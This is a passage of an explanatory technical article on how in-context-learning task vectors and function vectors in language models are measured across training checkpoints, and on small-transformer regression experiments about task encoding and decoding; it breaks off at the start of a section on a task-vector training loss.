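# How task vectors form during training and change under fine-tuning

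## What task vectors are and how they are measured during training

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the text "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a capable model continues with "Lima". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer from the two pairs that the arrow stands for "capital of" and then apply that relation to Peru.

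In 2023 two research groups found that, on many simple tasks such as naming a country's capital, a language model represents the task as a single vector of activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. This vector is called a task vector. When researchers copy it into the model as it processes "Peru →" with no examples before it, the model often still answers "Lima". An untrained network has no task vectors, a finished language model often has one for each of dozens of tasks, and further training on new material can change them. To learn when they form and how fine-tuning changes them, researchers measure the same network at many points in its training. A few seemingly technical choices about how to measure them can change the conclusion.

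### Heads, the residual stream and checkpoints

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for every token position. Each layer adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. For the last position of a prompt,

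$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ comes from a small network that works on one position at a time and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $\ell$. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head spreads weights over the tokens so far, takes a weighted mix of what it finds at them, and adds the mix to the vector at the current position. So whatever the arrow after "Peru" gains from the French and Japanese examples, it gains through attention heads. And because the outputs of the heads simply add up, a researcher can isolate one head's contribution, average it over many prompts, or insert it into a different run.

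Activation patching is the standard way to test whether an activation has a causal effect on a model's output, which correlations between activations and tasks cannot establish. The researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with one from another run, and if the answer changes, the activation had an effect.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. Most developers release only the final weights, but a few open model families, such as Pythia and OLMo, also come with earlier checkpoints. Nearly everything known about task vectors during the pretraining of real language models comes from Pythia and OLMo.

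### Two ways to extract the vector

At the final arrow, the model has access to both the examples and the query, so a hidden state taken there might hold a partly computed answer, such as "Lima", instead of the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, avoided this by using a dummy query. They ran the model on the examples followed by an irrelevant word and an arrow, and saved the hidden state at that arrow after some layer $L$. Then they ran the model on the real query and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the state at the arrow at layer $L$ with the saved vector. The remaining layers produced the answer. They chose $L$ by testing every layer on a development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in the three LLaMA models they plotted, which had 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

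Across 18 tasks with one-token answers, the procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10–20% for a model that saw only the query. In a harder test, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for turning them into gerunds, the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector in 77% and 78% of cases. The later layers evidently rely on the vector far more than on the examples.

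Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from a similar observation. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, the model then produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. A whole hidden state carries much besides the task, though, so they went looking for the particular heads that deliver it:

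1. Run the model on prompts that demonstrate task $t$, and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average $\bar{a}^t$. Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts of ten examples each.
2. Build prompts with shuffled labels, such as "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Peru →", in which the pairs no longer follow the rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, patch in one head's average output from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
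4. Do this for every head, average over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effect. Call this set $\mathcal{A}$.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads on the task.

The result is the function vector (FV):

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t$$

Ten of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough to build the vector. Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way up the network, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the state. Averaged over six tasks, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% without examples and from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing skill the vector can elicit.

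Todd and colleagues conclude that a task vector triggers a computation in the layers above the one where it is added. A fixed offset, as in word arithmetic, can't explain how the vector works for antonyms, because an offset that leads from "big" to "small" and also from "small" to "big" would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues also found that the vector has almost no effect when they add it in the last layers, where an offset should work as well as anywhere. This matters for studying training because the model has to develop both heads that deliver the vector and later layers that respond to it, and a measurement that needs both can fail if either is missing.

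Averaging over a hundred prompts to get one vector per task hides how individual examples contribute. Later work measures these contributions. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a function vector for each prompt, and a smaller one for each example by restricting the last token's attention to that example and the query. A weighted sum of the example vectors approximates the full vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The paper also finds that when prompts mix clear and ambiguous examples, the relevant heads give more attention to the clear ones. The main conjecture of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is likewise that hidden-state vectors are linear combinations of the examples.

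A fixed vector also works only on some tasks. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a prompt contains examples, a head's output $u$ always equals $w\,u' + b$. Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of its attention that falls outside them, and $b$ is what it retrieves from them. A fixed vector can stand in for $b$, but it cannot scale down what the head takes from the query. Xiong and colleagues report that fixed vectors recover much of the benefit of examples on translation or capitalisation but fail when the answer needs several steps of reasoning over the input. Hendel and colleagues had noted the same limit in their own work. The method works on capitals, antonyms and verb forms, and most of the evidence about training comes from these tasks.

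The term "task vector" also has an older meaning. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) defines it as the model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before, $\tau_t = \theta_{\text{ft}}^t - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. That vector has one entry for every weight, which means billions in a large model, and it exists only after fine-tuning. The activation vector has a few thousand entries, and the model produces it in a single pass over a prompt. Hendel and colleagues knew about the earlier meaning and reused the term because they saw a shared motivation.

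### Scoring induction heads

Function vectors and induction heads are competing explanations of in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again, an induction head attends to "Curie" and raises its probability. It copies a token without representing a task. This helps little with the prompt about capitals, because "Lima" doesn't appear in it. Even so, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, made these heads the leading candidate for the mechanism behind in-context learning, and studies of function vectors during training usually track both induction heads and function vector heads.

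Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, score induction as follows. They draw 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ and write the same sequence out a second time. At each token of the second copy, an ideal induction head would put all its attention on the token that came next in the first copy. The score adds up the attention that the head actually puts there,

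$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

and Yin and Steinhardt normalise it to lie between 0 and 1 and average it over 1,000 random sequences. The tokens are random for a reason that *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) spells out: in nonsense text, ordinary word statistics cannot produce the pattern by accident.

Papers compute the matching score on different inputs, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), by Crosbie and Shutova, repeats 50 tokens four times and finds that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with the highest at 0.98. The matching score measures only which token a head attends to. A separate copying score measures what the head does with that token, but Crosbie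 and Shutova leave it out, arguing that a high matching score already identifies induction heads.

### The FV score and the floor effect

For function vectors, Yin and Steinhardt turn steps 1 to 3 of Todd's procedure into a score for each head. The FV score is the gain in the correct answer's probability when a head's average output on a task replaces its output on a prompt with shuffled labels:

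$$S_{FV}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}^t) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

They average it over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. The FV heads are the heads that rank near the top, which in their study means the highest 2%.

In an invented example, a trained model gets the shuffled prompt "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Peru →" and gives "Lima" a probability of 0.10. The researcher replaces one attention head's output with its average output on correctly paired country-to-capital prompts, and the probability rises to 0.16. The head's FV score on this prompt is the increase, 0.06.

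The score is harder to interpret at a checkpoint from early in the same model's training, when the model cannot yet do the task. On the shuffled prompt, "Lima" has a probability of 0.0001, and it is no higher with proper examples. Patching the same head does not change the probability, so the score is zero. At least three states of the network could produce this result. The head may carry no information about the task. Its output may already differ reliably between capital prompts and antonym prompts, but the later layers do not yet respond to the difference. Or both the head and the later layers may work, but the weights do not yet contain the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru. This problem is called the floor effect. When a model cannot produce the right answer under any conditions, a score based on that answer cannot show which parts of the mechanism have already formed.

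Scoring the patch by the absolute change in probability can also hide an effect at early checkpoints. Suppose the patch tripled the probability at the early checkpoint, from 0.0001 to 0.0003, and raised it from 0.10 to 0.16 in the trained model. The early increase is larger in relative terms, but its score is only 0.0002, which would be barely visible on a plot beside the trained model's 0.06.

Todd and colleagues avoided floor effects by scoring only what the model could do. They included a task only if the model's accuracy with ten examples beat the score for always giving the most common answer, which left 18 tasks for GPT-J, and they kept only prompts on which the model ranked the correct answer first. That works for one finished model. Over a series of checkpoints, however, the list of included tasks would grow as training went on, so changes in the average score would reflect both better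 heads and the addition of harder tasks. Yin and Steinhardt do not filter tasks or prompts this way. Their induction score measures only an attention pattern, which doesn't depend on knowing facts or answering correctly, so an early zero does mean that the pattern is missing. Their finding that FV heads appear later in Pythia's training than induction heads therefore compares a score that depends on how well the model can do the tasks with one that does not.

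A low score in a finished model also doesn't prove that it lacks function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt measured very low FV scores in Llama 2 7B and suggest differences in architecture as a possible reason. But when they summed the outputs of its top heads and added the result to shuffled prompts, the model recovered most of its normal accuracy, as did nearly all of the twelve models they tested. One possible explanation is that more heads produce the effect together, so each contributes little by itself. The experiment does not settle this, but it is a reason to check the whole vector as well as the individual heads.

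*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning (2025)* gives a criterion for the whole vector, which counts as formed when performance with the vector inserted is close to performance with examples and better than performance without them. The definition sets no threshold for "close". In another invented example, a checkpoint answers 80% of queries correctly with examples, 10% without them, and 75% with the vector, so the vector has formed. If accuracy with the vector were only 12%, it would not have formed, even though the model learns well from examples. The criterion can therefore distinguish a model that lacks the vector from one that lacks the skill, which the FV score alone cannot do, but it is uninformative when all three accuracies are near zero.

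### Task decodability

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song et al., 2025) tests whether the hidden states of prompts from different tasks lie in different regions of activation space, without using the model's answers. Han, Song and colleagues take $N = 100$ prompts for each task and record the hidden state at the token just before the answer. They then predict each prompt's task by a vote among the $k = 10$ closest hidden states from all the other prompts. Task decodability (TD) is the fraction of prompts whose task is predicted correctly. They compute TD at every layer and report the layer that separates the tasks best, which in their models lies in the middle of the network.

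TD doesn't require the model to answer, so it can in principle detect a case that the FV score misses, where a checkpoint can tell the tasks apart but cannot yet perform them. However, high TD shows only that the activations contain information about the task, and the model may still use that information poorly. Han and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, given four examples. When they added a prompt designed to strengthen the signal about the task, average TD rose from 0.68 to 0.97, but accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 34.4%.

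TD also depends heavily on which tasks are compared, a limitation Han and colleagues acknowledge. Capital prompts contain countries and arithmetic prompts contain digits, so almost any network will separate the two whether or not it has inferred a task. Han and colleagues therefore compare tasks with near-identical inputs. In one set, every prompt shows pairs of five-digit binary numbers and only the hidden operator differs (AND, OR, XOR and so on), alongside a Null class whose outputs are random. With seven classes, guessing would score about 0.14. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B averaged a TD of 0.43 on this set, which is well above chance but far from clean separation. The same score on dissimilar tasks would be much weaker evidence that the model had inferred the task.

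### Re-selecting heads or following a fixed set

A curve of FV scores over training also requires a decision about which heads to plot. The researcher can pick the top 2% afresh at every checkpoint, or pick a set once and follow it through. The two can give opposite pictures of the same network. Suppose, again with invented scores, that one head does the work early in training and another takes over later:

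| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Head B | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Top head, chosen afresh each time | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top head at the end (B), followed throughout | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Top head at the start (A), followed throughout | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Choosing afresh makes the mechanism appear stable and hides the turnover. Following only B makes the mechanism appear to emerge late, because this excludes whatever performed the same function before B. Following only A makes the mechanism appear to decline, although the network as a whole has lost nothing.

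Selecting the top-scoring heads also inflates their average score by chance. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. Even if every score at an early checkpoint were noise around zero, the best 20 would average above zero, and a curve based on heads re-selected at each checkpoint would start too high. Choosing heads by their final scores avoids this inflation at the early checkpoints but not at the last one. Choosing heads on some tasks and scoring them on others would reduce the problem in both designs. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, and one score that is high by chance can determine the whole curve.

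Yin and Steinhardt report head scores in two ways over eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. They average over the top 2% of heads, re-selected at each checkpoint, to measure how strong the mechanism is at that point. They also trace individual heads, shading each line by the head's final score, and only these traces can show whether a given head changes its role. Studies that use function vectors to explain forgetting in fine-tuning must also choose which heads to compare before and after. If they keep the heads that mattered in the original model, a fall in those heads' scores may mean that the model has lost the task or that other heads now perform it.

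## How encoding a task and carrying it out are learned together in a small transformer

Han and colleagues found that a small transformer learned to separate tasks in its activations at about the same time as it learned to treat them differently. They think task vectors arise from these two abilities together. They trained the transformer on an artificial problem so that they could set the tasks themselves and calculate the best achievable error. Whether a network learns to separate tasks before it can perform them is hard to study in a large language model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks the training text contains or how good the best possible answer to a prompt would be.

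### Inferring the task, then predicting

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Abstractions*, the first version of the same paper, start from a Bayesian account of in-context learning. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the examples in the prompt, $x_*$ the query, $y_*$ the answer and $z$ the hidden task. Then

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \int P(y_* \mid x_*, z)\, P(z \mid \mathcal{D})\, dz$$

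The integral averages the predictions under all possible tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the examples. After the single pair "France → Paris", the task could be to name the capital or the largest city. Adding "Australia → Canberra" shifts nearly all the weight to naming the capital, because Australia's largest city is Sydney.

Task encoding corresponds to $P(z \mid \mathcal{D})$ and task decoding to $P(y_* \mid x_*, z)$. The equation describes only what an ideal predictor outputs. A network could produce similar outputs without any activation that represents the task, by comparing the query directly with each example. Evidence for the account therefore has to come from the network's internals.

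Two studies found activations in small transformers that fit the weighted average. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, report that on familiar tasks the network combines its learned task vectors with nonnegative weights that sum to one. On novel tasks, it uses directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Predicting well required inferring which chain had produced a sequence. The network formed a vector that represented the probabilities of the candidate chains rather than the raw counts of transitions between states.

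### A regression problem with a hidden basis

In the experiment by Han and colleagues, each training sequence contains 20 examples of one linear relation. An input $x_i$ is a list of 16 random numbers, and the output is

$$y_i = W^\top x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is a little noise and $W$ is a list of 16 weights. Twelve of the weights are zero. The other four occupy one of four fixed sets of positions, called bases and labelled $B_1$ to $B_4$, which do not overlap and together cover all 16 positions. For every sequence, the researchers pick a basis at random and draw four new weights from a standard normal distribution. The network has to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.

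The basis serves as the hidden task. The network cannot memorise the weights, because they are new in every sequence, but over many sequences it can learn that the nonzero weights always fall in one of four places.

Suppose $B_1$ covers positions 1 to 4 and the weights for one sequence are 2, −1, 0.5 and 3. Each example gives one equation. If the network has identified the basis, it has only four unknowns to solve for, so four examples are normally enough. Otherwise it has 16 unknowns and may need up to 16 examples. The LASSO, a regression method that pushes most weights towards zero, can succeed with fewer than 16 because most of the weights are zero, but it still needs more than four.

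A simple calculation shows how much the basis helps a predictor that fits the $n$ examples so far using the smallest possible weights on $d$ positions. If the noise is negligible and the true weights lie within those positions, the expected squared error is $4(1 - n/d)$ until $n$ reaches $d$, where 4 is the average sum of the squared true weights.

| Examples so far | Error with 4 positions | Error with 12 positions | Error with 16 positions |
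|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of four examples is slightly idealised, because the network also has to infer the basis from the examples. With four adjustable weights, any of the four bases can fit any four examples. A fifth usually identifies the right basis, since weights fitted under a wrong one will predict it incorrectly. The curves are still far enough apart that Han and colleagues can infer from the errors alone which kind of regression a checkpoint is doing.

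This problem differs in one respect from the prompt about capitals. The basis doesn't determine the answer, because the weights still have to come from the examples. For this experiment the Bayesian formula becomes

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} P(B_k \mid \mathcal{D})\, P(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}, B_k)$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ in both factors. A vector that carried only the basis would therefore fail the usual test of a task vector, because the test prompt has no examples. At most it can select which regression the network runs on the examples in front of it.

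The network uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. Han and colleagues trained it for 80,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, with each of five random seeds. They report the width, the length of the vector at each position, as 128 in the main text but 256 in an appendix. The appendix also reports a total of 9.5 million parameters, which fits only a width of 256.

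### Three stages of training

The four bases are equally difficult, so the data favours none of them. But in the run that Han and colleagues describe in most detail, the error on $B_1$ dropped abruptly around epoch 10, while the errors on the other three fell together in two smaller steps, near epochs 10 and 40.

The activations after layer 5 changed along with the errors. Han and colleagues plotted them with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane that is designed to keep neighbours together. At first, all four bases shared a cluster, and the network's errors resembled those of a weighted LASSO over all 16 positions. Then the $B_1$ sequences formed a separate cluster while the other three bases stayed together, and the network switched to four-dimensional regression for $B_1$. By the end of training, each basis had its own cluster and the network used four-dimensional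 regression for all of them.

The small early improvement on $B_2$, $B_3$ and $B_4$ may occur because a network that has learned to recognise $B_1$ can also detect when a sequence does not come from $B_1$, which leaves 12 positions to consider instead of 16. In the table, this lowers the error after eight examples from 2.0 to 1.3, a much smaller reduction than knowing the basis gives.

Chance appears to determine which basis separates first. In two of the three further runs shown in the appendix, a single basis again separated from the others, but in the third the error fell at the same pace for all four. Training therefore often passes through the middle stage but does not have to.

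Han and colleagues also trained a network on six bases in 24 dimensions. One basis separated after about 100 epochs and another after about 200, but the remaining four did not separate from one another until around epoch 300. The errors again diverged as the clusters did, which is better evidence that the two changes go together than a single drop would be.

### Swapping the activations at layer 5

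To check whether the clusters contributed to the fall in error, Han and colleagues used activation patching. They took sequences from one basis, replaced the activations after layer 5 with the average activations for a chosen basis, and measured the change in error. They did this at epoch 20, when only $B_1$ had separated, and again at the end of training.

At epoch 20, patching between $B_1$ and any other basis sharply raised the error. Patching among $B_2$, $B_3$ and $B_4$ had no effect or lowered the error slightly, as did patching in a basis's own average. At the end of training, patching in the average of any other basis raised the error substantially. Patching in a basis's own average lowered the error more clearly than at epoch 20, presumably because it removed some of the network's uncertainty about the basis.

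Han and colleagues conclude that the network had two decoding procedures at epoch 20, one for $B_1$ and one for the rest, and four at the end of training. The jumps in error do show that the later layers use the information in the clusters. Because a basis's own average helps, the wrong basis's average probably doesn't do harm just by overwriting the activations.

The evidence that only two procedures existed at epoch 20 is weaker. If sequences from $B_2$, $B_3$ and $B_4$ produce nearly the same activations at layer 5, their averages are nearly the same too, and swapping them changes almost nothing. This would happen even if the later layers could treat the three bases differently, because they would receive nearly the same input for all three. The result shows that the network was not using separate procedures for the three bases at that point, but the later layers may already have learned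 them.

An increase in error also doesn't show whether the patched network is running the regression for $B_2$ on a $B_1$ sequence, as the encoding-decoding account predicts, or just predicting badly. In a more specific test, Gibson and colleagues took the vector formed on a sequence from one of their Markov chains and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state according to the first chain's transition probabilities, so the vector had switched the network to the first chain's task.

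In response to reviewers, Han and colleagues removed attention heads from their trained network one at a time and measured how much the error rose on 100 sequences from each basis. In layer 5, different heads mattered for different bases. They take this as direct evidence that the network contains four structurally distinct regression algorithms. But heads in layer 5 help produce the activations that separate the bases, so a head that matters only for $B_1$ could be detecting $B_1$ instead of carrying out its regression. The same pattern in later layers would be stronger evidence for separate decoding procedures.

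### Tasks that share an algorithm

In the main experiment, each task depends on different positions, so the network benefits greatly from telling the tasks apart. Han and colleagues also trained it on eight overlapping bases, four sharing one half of the 16 positions and four sharing the other half. Around epoch 5, the error fell steeply and equally for all eight, and the activations split into two clusters, one for each half. Within each half, the bases stayed mixed together. The network seems to have learned to identify only the half, which reduces the problem from 16 positions to eight.

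Han and colleagues describe these bases as unseparated even at convergence, and suggest that something similar could happen in language models, where many tasks overlap in meaning. But the run lasted 50 epochs, and the network with six bases took about 300 to separate all its tasks, so a longer run might have produced finer clusters.

A mixture of different kinds of regression produced even less separation. Han and colleagues trained the same architecture on equal shares of four kinds:

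- linear regression
- sparse linear regression
- leaky-ReLU regression, which shrinks the output of a linear relation when it is negative
- quadratic regression

The network learned the first three tasks but failed at the quadratic one. Task decodability at layer 6 barely changed during training, and the middle layers never formed distinct clusters. When Han and colleagues removed individual attention heads, the same heads mattered for all three learned tasks.

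They attribute the result to a shared algorithm. Ordinary linear regression also solves the sparse problem, although it needs more examples than a method that knows which weights are zero. For leaky ReLU, the network can run a linear regression and rescale the outputs according to their sign. Because one procedure can serve all three tasks, the network has little pressure to encode which one is present. In-context learning can therefore succeed even when the task is hard to decode, as long as the tasks don't require different computations.

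The published account of this experiment is inconsistent. One passage in the appendix of Han and colleagues describes clearly separable activations for each kind of regression, but the measurements they posted for reviewers show no such separation. The appendix's tests on individual heads also weakly support the shared algorithm. According to a caption, removing any single head had minimal impact, and such small effects are weak evidence of which heads the tasks share.

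### Whether encoding and decoding depend on each other

Han and colleagues define their mechanism as a two-stage process whose parts are "mutually dependent". This is plausible for a finished network, but it is a much stronger claim about training. It would mean that the network must begin to separate the tasks before it can learn to treat them differently, and vice versa. In the regression experiment, the researchers observed training without intervening, so they could see that the two changes coincided but not whether either was needed for the other.

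A short calculation shows why the difference matters. Let $e$ measure how well the early layers separate the tasks and $d$ how differently the later layers treat them, with both starting near zero. If neither is any use without the other, the loss early in training is roughly

$$L \approx L_0 - c\,e\,d$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Training then increases $e$ at a rate proportional to $d$, and $d$ at a rate proportional to $e$. Both barely move for a long time and then rise together. But suppose each reduces the loss by itself:

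$$L \approx L_0 - a\,e - b\,d$$

In this case, $e$ and $d$ can still rise over the same period, even though neither depends on the other. A plot of $e$ and $d$ over time may not distinguish the two cases, especially if the checkpoints are far apart. Han and colleagues' layer-by-layer maps come from epochs 5, 20 and 100, so they cannot show whether the cluster for $B_1$ formed just before, just after or at the same time as the drop in error at epoch 10. In the checkpoints of OLMo-7B, decodability and accuracy also rise together, but more gradually.

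On their project page, Han, Song and colleagues suggest that the network can develop a different optimal algorithm for each task only once the tasks have become fully separable. If so, decoding depends on encoding, but this doesn't establish that encoding also depends on decoding.

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change one part during training and see what happens to the other. Gibson and colleagues did this for an induction head, which also has two parts: an earlier attention layer that looks back at the previous state, and a later one that uses that information to find matches. A simple approximation suggests that neither part helps without the other, as in the product formula. Their fuller calculation found that the data also gave each part a small training signal that did not depend on the other. When they altered the sequences to remove this signal for the earlier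 layer, the later layer's matching still grew in proportion to training time $t$, but the earlier layer's attention to the previous state grew as $t^2$ instead of $t$. The equations predict this if the earlier layer's attention grows only through its link with the later layer. An induction head does not encode a task, so the result is not direct evidence about task vectors, but the same method could be applied to them.

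Gibson and colleagues also found that, with fewer than about 94 chains in the training set, their network normally learned to recognise each chain and recall its transition probabilities. With more chains, it first formed an induction head, which estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself. When the researchers supplied the chain's true identity to the network's last processing block throughout training, this threshold rose about tenfold. They attribute the change to a race between the two solutions. When the network no longer has to work out the identity, it learns chain-specific predictions sooner, before an induction head can form. This supports the view that learning to decode a task depends on having a usable encoding of it. It leaves open whether the network would learn to encode the chains if its later layers could not use the information.

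Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, come closer to testing the other direction. They split a transformer into two parts. One part compresses the examples into a short vector, and the other predicts the answer from only that vector and the query. The split model performed about as well as an ordinary transformer on queries like those in training. Both did much worse on regression queries spread three times as widely as in training.

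When the network failed to generalise, the cause was usually its decoder, the part that makes predictions from the vector, which worked only on familiar queries. On most tasks with known hidden variables, such as the weights in a linear regression, a linear readout could recover those variables accurately from the vector. Training the network explicitly to encode them brought almost no improvement. But when Mittal and colleagues replaced the learned decoder with the correct formula, the network generalised well on most tasks. A network can therefore learn a good encoding without a fully general decoder, though it may still need one that works on the training data.

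Nonlinear regression was an exception, with the network performing poorly even when it had the correct formula. Mittal and colleagues conjecture that the hidden variables, the weights of a small neural network, were too hard to infer from the examples. If so, a correct decoder isn't enough to produce a good encoding.

Han and colleagues argue instead that the split network had no advantage in that study because ordinary transformers learn the hidden variables too. This could explain why the two networks performed equally, but not why the correct formula helped so much. Mittal and colleagues also looked for activations that they could change to make the network answer as if the hidden variables were different. They found them in the split network but not in the ordinary transformer. The layer-5 patches in the regression experiment did affect an ordinary transformer, but that test was easier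 to pass. It involved only four discrete bases and required a change in error, not the correct answer for the new task.

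## What decides whether training produces a compact task vector

In the four-basis regression experiment, activations in the middle of the network identified the task, but the network still needed the examples to answer. A task vector in the strict sense replaces the examples, and small transformers can learn to use examples well without developing one. Whether they develop one depends on the network's depth, the prompt's layout and the training data.

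### A partial replacement for the examples

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, studies GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt has its own list $w$ of six weights, each input $x_i$ is a list of six random numbers, and the output is $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The weight lists come from six clusters, each centred on a list with one weight equal to 1 and the other five equal to 0. The main network has 3 layers, 4 attention heads per layer and vectors of length 64, and each prompt contains up to 63 examples.

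A prompt begins with a placeholder token $z$, followed by $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. To extract a vector, the researchers saved the hidden state at a $y_i$ token after some layer. Tokens in these networks cannot attend to later tokens, so this state contains no information about the next query. The researchers then gave the network only $z$ and a new query, and replaced the state at $z$ with the saved vector.

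The three-layer network predicted outputs from the vector alone with a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. It did somewhat better with the examples themselves.

Part of this improvement could come from information about which cluster the weights belong to. The baseline of 1.2 is consistent with weights that vary around their cluster centre with a standard deviation of 1/4. The paper gives 1/4 as the variance, but that would put the baseline near 2.3. With a standard deviation of 1/4, a predictor given only the cluster would have an error of $6 \times 1/16$, or about 0.38. Predictions from the vector have a lower error, so the vector probably also carries some information about the individual weights.

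One attention head in the second layer suggests how the vector builds up. At each $y_i$, the head attends to that token and to the previous output, $y_{i-1}$. At each $x_i$, it attends mainly to $y_{i-1}$. The network seems to store an estimate of the task at the output tokens, update it with each example and use it at the next query.

The measurement needs many prompts. The error of 0.25 comes from 50 prompts that share the same weights, and with a single prompt the vector did no better than guessing. The paper's formula uses the 50 prompts only to choose the layer, but the text says that more prompts give "more concentrated and purified" vectors, which suggests that the researchers also averaged the vectors across prompts.

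The layout of the prompt turned out to be decisive. Hendel and colleagues had taken their vectors from an arrow between input and output. When the Wisconsin group put a separator token in that place during training, they could no longer extract a useful vector. They tried four methods:

- overwriting the state, as before
- adding the difference between the states with and without examples
- adding only the main direction of that difference
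- replacing the states in all layers with a learned mix of the saved state and the query's own state

All four found task information only in the layout without separators. The activations at the separator looked nearly identical whichever weights the prompt used. The researchers suspect that a language model has learned from ordinary text what an arrow means and summarises the task there, while a small network uses the separator only for extra computation.

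### Deeper networks and longer prompts

The group then varied the depth from 3 to 8 layers and the input length from 4 to 9 numbers. Vectors were clearest with 4 to 7 numbers and 3 to 5 layers, though most of these were still noisy. With six numbers, the three-layer network's vector was in the second layer. At five or six layers, the state from any single layer gave nearly random predictions.

More examples did not always help either. Vectors were clearest around the point where the in-context error levelled off, and often faded afterwards. In a four-layer network with five-number inputs, for instance, the vector was clearest at about the fourth example and later became useless.

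The Wisconsin group give two explanations for the effect of depth. A deeper network may spread the task information over several layers, or it may have enough capacity to approximate the least-squares solution directly from the examples, without storing an estimate of the weights. Replacing the state at one layer would fail in both cases. The fourth extraction method, which changes all layers at once, could help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper compares the methods only on three-layer networks. Spreading the task across layers is therefore a plausible explanation for the failures in deeper networks, but the experiments don't measure it directly.

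Depth alone cannot prevent a task vector from forming, since language models with dozens of layers have them. The kind of task also matters. On a sinusoidal problem, $y = \sin(w^\top x)$, a six-layer network most often kept its best vector in the third layer. A third problem required the network to compute $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$, with $a$ and $b$ each taking one of three values. Widening the network from 64 to 256 made the vectors less distinct on both regression problems but more distinct on this one. The researchers suggest that a shortcut like least squares is harder to find when the inputs are arbitrary tokens. But this problem also has only nine possible tasks, while the regression weights vary continuously, so the comparison can't separate the effect of arbitrary tokens from the effect of having few tasks.

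Another experiment restricted attention to the last 3, 5 or 7 tokens. The vectors became stronger and stayed stable as the prompt grew, but accuracy with examples fell slightly. The researchers reason that a network needs only the current input and a stored summary of the task, so a narrow window should make the network more likely to keep such a summary.

A simpler explanation for the stability may be that the window limits the network to a few examples. With a window of three tokens, each layer can reach only two tokens further back, so a five-layer network can use at most the last ten tokens, or about five examples. The unrestricted network also had a usable vector after the first few examples and lost it later. The limit would also explain why wider windows improved in-context learning but weakened the vectors.

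### Training a network to answer from the vector

Since ordinary training gave weak vectors, the Wisconsin group added a second term to the training objective, the task vector prompting loss:

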